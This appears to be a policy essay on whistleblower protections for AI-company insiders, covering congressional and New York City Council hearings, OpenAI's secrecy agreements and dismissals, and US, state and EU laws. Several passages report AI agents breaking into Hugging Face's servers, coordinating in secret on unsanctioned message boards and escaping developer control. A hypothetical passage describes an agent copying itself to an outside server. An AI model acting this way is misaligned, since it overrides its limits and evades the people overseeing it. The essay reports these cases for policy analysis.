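A plaintiff needs an injury to sue over. Mississippi could count what it had spent on sick smokers, but nobody could have sued over GPT-4 being easy to steal if nobody had stolen it. Authors and newspapers were suing AI companies over copyright, but security, rushed testing and career incentives, three of the four witnesses' main subjects, had little to do with those claims.

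There had also been no accident. Saunders told the senators that a large AI disaster could set the industry back as Chernobyl had set back nuclear power, and Blumenthal drew a comparison to a food company after a listeria outbreak. Both were asking Congress to act before a disaster, though it usually acts only after one. Harris's acquaintance at Facebook had identified the difficulty. Senators who pass a law to prevent a disaster cannot prove that it worked, just as engineers cannot prove at a performance review that their preventive work did.

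In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 in flight. In April, five months before the AI hearing, Blumenthal chaired a hearing of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations at which Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, said the company had taken shortcuts in assembling another airliner, the 787. The Federal Aviation Administration was already investigating his claims and had stopped Boeing from increasing its production of 737s. Boeing's chief executive testified in June. Boeing disputed what Salehpour said, and he was not obviously a better witness than Saunders, but the agency could inspect the aircraft, and Boeing had to answer to it whatever Congress did.

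The calendar is a simpler explanation, but probably only a partial one, because the pattern persisted when the same sponsors had a new Congress. The AI hearing took place seven weeks before a national election, in a Congress with about three and a half months left. Few new bills become law in such a period, even when a regulator supports them and an accident has prompted them. In the new Congress, the sexual-image bill, which had identifiable victims, became law within five months, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal did not introduce their testing bill until September.

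### The argument for building a record

Defenders of hearings like this one would say that passing a bill within months is the wrong test. Congress took 15 years to legislate after the tobacco hearings, and by then neither the public nor the industry's lawyers could plausibly say the problem was new. Members drafting a bill years later can also quote the sworn testimony, and if a company challenges the law, judges may look at what Congress had heard.

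The whistleblower proposal is the best evidence for this view. Saunders and Toner explained under oath, with examples from their own industry, why a law limited to illegal conduct would miss the dangers that worried them, and the May 2025 bill covers dangers that break no law. Grassley might have written it that way without their testimony, because the June open letter had made the same argument. The hearing added named witnesses and a sympathetic response from senators of both parties.

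The tobacco record was much fuller, though. It included a suppressed study, the executives' denials and a company's admission about its high-nicotine plant, and later investigators could check all of these against internal papers. Most of the AI record consists of opinions, forecasts and incidents that newspapers had already reported. Saunders's statement about the access controls is an exception because it concerns specific systems at OpenAI during the three years he worked there. A committee could still ask the company for the security records that would test it.

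Testifying can also build a witness's standing with a committee. Toner testified before the Judiciary Committee again in April 2026, according to CSET (2026), the Georgetown centre she now leads as interim director. This time the senators wanted her advice on Chinese firms copying American AI models.

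## Secrecy agreements at AI companies and the laws on reporting

Four months before the September 2024 hearing, OpenAI stopped using the threat of lost compensation to keep former employees quiet. The company paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Employees earned these units over several years, a process called vesting, and a researcher's holding could be worth millions of dollars. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release, or the company could cancel even the vested units. The release included a lifelong non-disparagement clause and barred signers from revealing that the agreement existed.

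Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's secrecy agreement. His refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article that argues for stronger whistleblower laws. Because he had not signed, he was free to say that the agreement existed.

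The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested units and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. A few days later Vox published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' units. He may have signed them without reading them closely. By 23 May OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their units, whether or not they had signed, and was releasing them from the non-disparagement clause unless the clause also bound the company.

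Press coverage changed OpenAI's position within a week, although no committee had held a hearing on the terms and no court had ruled on them. In 1994, it had taken a congressman's televised question to release the Philip Morris scientists from their secrecy agreements. One likely reason OpenAI changed its position is that it needed researchers whom its rivals were eager to hire, and those researchers were reading the coverage. The change helped people who had already left, but it did not stop other companies from writing similar terms, and OpenAI's ordinary confidentiality agreements stayed in force.

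### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo and Saunders signed it, and six others did so anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to promise:

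- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or to withhold earned pay as a punishment for it;
- to set up an anonymous way of reporting to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let employees discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

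The last promise was the most demanding for a company, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that people should first use an anonymous internal process if an adequate one existed.

In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI insiders had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under the 2011 rule against impeding reports to the commission. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agreements made employees give up any right to a whistleblower award and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The rule can apply to privately held companies, as OpenAI was. In 2023 the SEC had fined another private company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing employees waive awards.

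OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC appears to have taken no public action on the complaint. A fine would have changed the contracts, but the rule covers only reports of possible securities violations, which warnings about dangerous models seldom involve.

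Warnings of this kind may become easier to report as AI companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic made its registration papers public on 26 October 2026, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers a company's employees once its shares trade on an exchange, so an engineer who knows that the company has misled investors about its safety tests could then report suspected fraud.

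### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats as cosponsors. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation for reporting, among other things, a "security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4 would qualify.

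The other is an "AI violation", which includes breaches of federal law connected with AI and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An engineer reporting such a failure would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed and that the company had not dealt with it properly. She would not have to name a law that her employer had broken.

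The bill protects reports to federal regulators, the Justice Department, people inside the company who can investigate, and any member of Congress, including those in the minority party. It does not list journalists or private safety organisations.

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department took too long to decide. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) summarises the remedy as reinstatement plus double back pay. The worker would have six years to file a claim, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), but would receive no reward for the report, unlike informants whose tips lead to a successful SEC case.

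An employment contract could not waive these rights or force a dispute over them into private arbitration. A company could still use an exit agreement like OpenAI's against a former employee who criticised it in a newspaper, but not against one who wrote to Congress.

The Senate bill had wide support but was still in committee more than a year after its introduction. Chuck Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate referred the bill to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, whose chairman was Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, Grassley welcomed a letter to Cassidy from 22 groups that backed the bill. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would lead a companion bill in the House.

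Grassley then tried twice to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September he sought unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill at once if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt had failed, but the Legal 500 does not record whether a colleague objected or Grassley withdrew the request. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, but Grassley's may not have been one of them.

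Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. As of 1 December, lawmakers were still arguing over what to add to the defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Congress neither adds the whistleblower protections to that bill nor passes S. 1792 separately, S. 1792 will expire on 3 January 2027. Grassley will lose his chairmanship at about the same time, but the Democratic cosponsors will be in the majority and could help him reintroduce it.

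### California's SB 53

California already has a law on AI insiders, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies only to the largest developers, those that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

The law protects far fewer people than Grassley's bill would. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. This part of the law does not protect contractors, or a product engineer who happens to see an alarming test result.

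A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public only if the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade its developer's or user's control.

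The employee may also report any violation of the Act. The Act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It also forbids false or misleading statements about that risk. If a company skips a test that its published plan requires, the employee can report a breach of law without showing that the model would have killed anyone.

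Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, and a developer may not adopt a contract that prevents them from doing so. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send a monthly update to whoever made the report, and pass reports to directors and officers every quarter.

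An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an injunction and recover legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. That is a much heavier burden than in most civil cases.

Congress may override SB 53. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal package. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the package would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would have displaced SB 53, but said after criticism that it would revise that part. By December Trahan was reworking the safety bill from the package so that it would displace only weaker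 state laws. How any of these proposals would affect SB 53's protection for employees is unclear.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health and safety. A launch that breaks no law in the United States can therefore be illegal in Europe if the company has handled such a risk badly, and an insider who reports it is reporting a breach of the law.

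The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and use a secure inbox to answer officials' questions. At first the tool offered only confidentiality. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has also given legal protection against retaliation to people who report breaches of the AI Act.

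The directive covers almost everyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and people who have left. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically violating it. They may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, who normally have three months to respond.

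Under the EU's whistleblower directive, insiders may also go to the press and keep their protection if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the insiders have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects disclosures to the press. The directive also prevents employers from using secrecy agreements against people who had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure necessary. Each member state writes the rules into its own law, so compensation varies by country. An engineer in San Francisco can report through the AI Office's tool, but if her employer dismisses her there, she is unlikely to get her job back under European law.

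### New York and Utah

New York's general labour law is the main state exception to the rule that insiders are protected only when they report something illegal. Since 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and many contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, such as Congress, a regulator or the police. Those who face retaliation can win reinstatement, lost pay and, in bad cases, punitive damages. The legislature did not write this law for AI, and a separate whistleblower bill was before the New York City Council in autumn 2026.

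Utah's House Bill 286, which the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia introduced in early 2026, would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for public safety and the protection of children, and would have barred them from punishing employees who reported safety concerns. In February the White House, also Republican, told the Republican-controlled legislature that it opposed the bill outright, and the legislature ended its session in March without passing it.

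### A lawful launch that worries an engineer

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco tests an assistant that answers questions about home repairs. In 9 of 300 conversations, it tells people to mix cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. Her managers add a warning to the opening screen and keep the launch date. No statute sets a limit on such errors, and the company has made no false claim about them.

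She can tell her managers, but if the company dismisses her for complaining, she probably has no claim. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of suspected violations, and she can't name one. SB 53 does not help either, because each accident would harm only one household. She can write to a senator, but the company may accuse her of breaking her confidentiality agreement. She would be safer asking a committee for a friendly subpoena.

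Suppose she tests a different model, an agent that does computing tasks on its own, and it copies itself to an outside server. The company believes it has fixed the fault. Since her job is to assess such risks, SB 53 protects her if she has reasonable cause to think that another escape could lead to more than 50 deaths. SB 53 would not protect a colleague in product design who saw the same log.

| Law | Poisonous advice | Escaping agent | Where she may report |
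|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792, if Congress passed it | Protected | Protected | Congress, federal agencies, inside the company |
| SB 53 | Not protected | Protected if the risk is catastrophic | State attorney general, federal authorities, inside the company |
| New York labour law, if she worked there | Protected | Protected | Usually the company first, then a public body |
| EU directive, if she worked there | Only if it breaches EU law | Probably protected | Inside the company, national authorities, the AI Office, sometimes the press |

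All four laws protect an employee who reports inside the company, but such a report may achieve little. According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Even an employee protected by law has to show why she lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, had a similar dispute with OpenAI in 2024, after he sent some board members a memo calling the company's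 security "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI accused him of leaking, but he said he had checked the document in question for sensitive details and that sharing such documents was normal there, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact. Early reports, such as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, did not identify the information or who had received it, so readers could easily assume that the alleged leak concerned the rogue agents.

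*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, gives a fuller account that differs from this. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of giving an outside safety researcher information about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to that person to disappear. A week later, the company called all three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

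The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as Global News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

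OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with them about keeping models monitorable and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. ETV Bharat reproduced the statement in *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

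Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but so would many people who are careful about security. OpenAI has not released its evidence, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation.

A lawsuit could force both sides to produce more evidence. SB 53 may well cover the researchers' internal warnings, since their jobs concerned safety, if they reasonably believed that the new designs posed a catastrophic risk. If they showed that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. But neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects sharing information with METR, because METR is a private organisation. A company could cite such contacts as its reason for a dismissal whether it wanted to remove a critic or had a real leak.

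Anthropic has since given METR staff what it calls "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except for certain categories such as model architectures. A rule like that lets researchers know in advance what they may say, and it would make a dispute like OpenAI's easier to judge. However, model architectures are the subject on which OpenAI's researchers wanted outside scrutiny.

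### Objections to broader protection

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" has a long history in cases about federal employees, although employers can object that it is too vague for a technology whose risks experts dispute. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job in 2004 after telling The Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be, and in 2011 the board that hears civil servants' appeals ordered her reinstated.

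By those tests, the engineer with nine poisonous answers has a good case. Saunders's forecast of a possible catastrophe would be much harder to fit within the standard, because nobody could verify its likelihood or date. Judges would probably protect test results more readily than forecasts, which should reassure employers but not the people most worried about future systems. S. 1792 is less settled on whether a company "appropriately" responded. Two competent engineers could disagree about that after every launch, and no court has yet interpreted the word in this setting.

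Trade secrets are a stronger objection, because a model's design may be worth billions of dollars and is easy to describe in a message. S. 1792 and SB 53 address it by limiting who may receive a report. In their last request, the Right to Warn signatories asked that employees be allowed to publish confidential information if other channels failed. Neither the bill nor the California law goes that far. The European directive comes closer, but people who publish are protected only if they meet set conditions, and a court can review whether they did.

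Limiting who can receive reports does less to address the security concern. Under S. 1792 an insider could describe an unfixed weakness to any of 535 members of Congress, whose offices differ in how well they protect sensitive information. A foreign intelligence service would find such a report useful. But without the report, only the company that has not fixed the weakness would know about it, and members of Congress already receive classified material. A single secure channel staffed by people who understand AI, such as the AI Office's tool, would reduce the risk, but S. 1792 would not create one.

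## Hearings in 2026: the New York City Council and Congress

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, saying that AI companies were "gambling" with human lives. He feared that AI could cause human extinction by the end of the decade, according to The Indian Express. Several current and former employees of the two companies voiced similar fears at about the same time. Congress already had reason to worry when these warnings came, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July.

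Members of both parties responded within a week. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, described a new House caucus for small AI businesses, which planned to start work on federal rules. Ted Lieu was promoting a bill, written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, that would make AI companies build in a switch that lets a human shut their systems down. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

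On 25 September, New York City Council speaker Julie Menin, a Democrat and former regulatory lawyer, announced a package of AI bills and a 5 October hearing on them. She told Fortune that AI had very little regulation in a city that regulates barber shops and nail salons (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*).

### Who came to the hearing, and why

Menin invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. None attended. The council had left open the possibility of subpoenas, and by 29 September four of the companies had agreed to send somebody else to testify under oath, according to *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026). The threat of subpoenas may have helped, but the companies also had reasons to come, since several had been publicly asking for regulation.

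SpaceXAI was the exception. On 28 September Menin and the council's general counsel issued a subpoena ordering Musk or another representative to appear, but nobody did. Menin called this a "direct violation of the subpoena" and promised to go to court, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). The council then told the company it would ask the New York Supreme Court, the state's main trial court, to enforce the order. The company asked for a meeting and agreed to testify on 16 October, according to ABC Color's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo de Nueva York sobre los riesgos* (2026). Because it gave in, no judge ruled on how far a city council's power extends over a company based in Texas.

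The New York City Council later called this its first subpoena on record against a private actor, and wrote that it had issued the subpoena after the company missed the hearing. Press reports from 29 September show that the council issued it before the hearing. The council must have been counting only companies, because two of the former employees testified under subpoena.

Those two were Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 without signing its exit agreement, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in June 2026. Both took part remotely. Both had already criticised the industry in public, so these were probably friendly subpoenas. The subpoenas may have given them little protection. If either man was outside New York State, a former employer could have argued that the council had no power to compel him and that he had therefore chosen to speak. Coxon volunteered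 and attended in person.

### What the former employees said

The hearing, which lasted nearly ten hours, was the council's first Committee of the Whole (a session of all 51 members) since 2022. Coxon told the members that on the current path humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that this could lead to human extinction. He blamed a start-up culture of moving fast and fixing things later, which he said suited a photo-sharing app but not the most powerful technology ever built.

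His most useful evidence was about the more mundane matter of how AI companies write code. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that he had spent the end of his time at Anthropic trying to "automate" himself. He said AI now writes most of the code at these companies and people no longer check it very carefully. A council member cannot test a forecast of extinction, but Anthropic could say how much of its code a person reviews before the company uses it, and an auditor could check the answer.

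Kokotajlo argued that companies may not notice when their safety work has failed. Engineers train an AI system rather than designing it part by part, as they would a bridge, and then have to infer from its behaviour what it has learned. He thought this made the field more like psychology than engineering. His example was the Hugging Face breach. The agents had scored reasonably well on tests of whether they would behave as intended, but they coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out. The breach illustrated his argument well, but he had left OpenAI more than two years before it, so he was interpreting other people's findings.

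Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. He also gave the most detailed account of trying to change a company from inside. He had opposed a contract between Google and the Pentagon because, he said, it put no limits on killer robots or mass surveillance. He wrote 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures for Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind at the time and passed them to two senior policy executives. According to Turner, the executives never finished evaluating the proposals, and Google signed the contract in the meantime.

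Of the three former employees, Turner gave testimony most like that of the Thiokol engineers, because he could describe a written warning, name the people who received it and say what happened next. The document also gives Google something specific to answer. But the city council could do little with his evidence because it has no say over a federal defence contract.

### What the companies answered

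Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The other three companies sent policy staff: Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Shane Cahill of Meta and Alice Friend of Google (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

Menin asked each panelist to quantify the risk in the worst catastrophic scenario. Dwyer replied, "I don't know," according to The Wall Street Journal's Dugan. She did not think it mattered whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, since "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Nobody on the panel gave a figure.

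Declining to give a number was defensible, because no one can reliably calculate the odds of an event that has never happened. The figures from Coxon and Turner were personal judgements. But Dario Amodei, the head of Graham's company, had publicly given a figure for the risk, and Menin could have asked Graham whether he agreed with it.

Dwyer then said that companies should not train a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that they could keep it under human control. That goes further than California's laws or Grassley's bill, neither of which requires developers to prove anything before they start training. OpenAI's agents had escaped its control that July, which raised the questions of whether OpenAI had made such a case for the models involved, who had judged it, and whether the council could see it.

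Menin also cited an interview published the day before in which Sam Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. She asked why the public should accept that trade. Dwyer said some risks were clearly unacceptable, but it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. Graham said Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and that state and local governments had a role in designing it.

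According to ABC Color, Menin asked the four, under oath, to commit their companies not to release any model that failed an internal test or an outside evaluation. Even a firm yes would have had limited value, because a policy manager may not have the authority to bind the company, and a company can change its tests. The lead bill in Menin's package would legally require outside validation.

A council member asked about the safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed. Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether the company had fired them for sharing information, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. She may well have been telling the truth. A committee that accepts a substitute for the chief executive can expect such answers. The seven tobacco chief executives whom Waxman questioned in 1994 could hardly have said they were not involved in company decisions.

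### SpaceXAI's turn

The same thing happened when SpaceXAI testified to the council's technology committee on 16 October. Its witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, works on government affairs. The committee also heard Devin Kim, a former employee who says the company fired him after he raised safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reported his claim that only 3 of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. Castillo Madrid testified that she knew nothing about his dismissal or his allegations.

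Kim is in a dispute with the company, which gives him a motive to exaggerate. But his figure is easy to check against staff records, and SpaceXAI had a witness under oath in the same room who could have contradicted it. The company had more than two weeks after the subpoena to prepare the witness. The committee can now ask the company in writing for its own figure.

Menin produced her best evidence that day without an insider, by showing the committee that Grok would generate a sexualised image of her within seconds. Castillo Madrid said the safety team could investigate that incident. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, had told the council on 5 October about her legal dispute with the company, in which she alleges that Grok made explicit images of her without her consent.

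### The bills before the council

Menin's package contains ten bills. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* gives the most detail about penalties and rewards, and together with the other reports it describes these main proposals:

- The lead bill would make it illegal to market, sell or deploy certain AI models in the city unless an outside body had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. A violation could cost up to $25,000 per instance.
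- People harmed by foreseeable misuse of an AI system, for instance after somebody had tricked it into ignoring its safeguards, could sue a company that had not taken reasonable precautions.
- City contractors would have to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours.
- The city's whistleblower protections would extend to employees and certain contractors who reported AI-related conduct that they reasonably believed to be a substantial and specific threat to public health or safety.
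- Anybody could complain to the city's consumer agency about a breach of its AI rules, and would receive 25% of any money the city recovered as a result.

The first proposal would require that a human operator have the technical means to shut the model down. Whoever runs the model would control the switch, although some reports describe it as "city-run."

Grassley's federal whistleblower bill offers no reward, so the 25% share is the most distinctive part of the package for insiders. If an engineer reported that her company had sold an unvalidated model to 40 businesses in the city, and the city collected the maximum for each sale, it would recover $1 million and pay her $250,000. That is a lot of money for most people, but far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked, and researchers at the largest companies may have more at stake.

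The two whistleblower proposals also cover different reports. One would protect insiders who report a danger, even a lawful one, while the other would reward them only for reporting a violation, because the reward would be a share of the penalty the city collects. The protection adds less than it seems to, because the state's labour law already covers reports of lawful dangers. If the council passed the lead bill, many dangers that are now lawful would become violations, and reporting them could also earn a reward.

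None of the ten measures in the AI package had passed when SpaceXAI testified, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*. The council's announcements up to mid-November cover decisions on horse-drawn carriages, veterans and shop prices, but no vote on the package.

### What a city can enforce

That November the council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing, in which shops use customers' personal data to charge them different prices for the same thing. According to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, the mayor has 30 days to sign a bill, and it becomes law if he does nothing. The council can override a veto with two thirds of its members, or 34 of 51. Once the ban is law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection investigates complaints and can fine a business up to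 $1,000 for each violation.

The city has also regulated AI before. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. It applies to hiring in the city, and the employer is usually easy to find.

Menin's lead bill also concerns the marketing, sale and use of AI in New York. That gives the city considerable leverage, because few AI companies would want to lose customers there, and a company that had paid for outside validation once could use the result everywhere. But the bill would not cover a model that a company was still training or testing in another state. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so a company could comply with the bill and still have a similar accident.

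New York City gets its powers from the state, and the state legislature can take them away. Federal law can override both city and state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, but Trump then created a Justice Department task force to sue states over such laws. Its first target was Colorado, which weakened its law five weeks after the department sued. A city that required a kill switch in every model on sale could expect a similar lawsuit, possibly from AI companies.

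### Letters, a briefing and an investigation in Congress

Some members of Congress wanted hearings even before Coxon resigned. On 10 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, members of the House wrote to Johnson asking him to schedule open hearings at once with the heads of the largest AI companies (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). By 25 September, when Menin announced her bills, Gioino judged that the federal response to Coxon had consisted of letters and investigations.

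The most prominent investigation is Josh Hawley's. In September he wrote to Altman as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, not the Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Sarah Wynn-Williams. In the letter, quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), Hawley alleged that OpenAI had known by May that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards, and that in early July its leaders had approved restarting the tests without understanding what the agents were doing. He called this "reckless". His letter is more specific than anything the senators had put to OpenAI in 2024, because he could use dates and events from reports on the breach. OpenAI could still choose what to send him unless he obtained a subpoena.

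Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the methods behind modern AI and left Google in 2023; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach as an independent researcher. Nobody from an AI company was due to speak.

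Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also asked the leaders of Congress for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier to have the government test advanced AI systems. They wrote that agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough. The leaders did not schedule a vote before the recess.

### How one senator can stop a bill

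On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, without a scheduled vote, but Ted Cruz objected. The bill was one of two on AI safety that Republican senators blocked that month. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported that Warner would keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the election.

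The Senate can take days to pass a contested bill in the ordinary way. The majority leader has to bring it to the floor, opponents can prolong the debate, and ending the debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. A senator can ask for unanimous consent to skip these steps. If nobody objects when the presiding officer asks, the bill passes without a recorded vote. One objection ends the attempt, and the objector does not have to give a reason.

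An objection blocks the only quick way to pass the bill, but the bill stays where it was and the sponsor can ask again the next day. Cruz was backing a bipartisan safety bill with Amy Klobuchar that month, so he presumably objected to Warner's text rather than to any law at all. Senators often make these requests knowing they will fail, because the objector then has to take public responsibility for blocking the bill.

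### The November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. When a social media user suggested televised trials of technology executives, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts replied that Congress would need to "plant new forests" for all its subpoenas. Lau and colleagues reported that likely committee leaders had promised investigations on subjects including AI companies, data centres, chip exports and government surveillance.

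In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, and 76% of voters opposed a new one in their community. Voters favoured restrictions on building them in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. A voter worried about electricity bills could have given the same answer as one worried about extinction, so the poll cannot show how many voters cared about the insiders' warnings.

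### Whether the insiders moved the lawmakers

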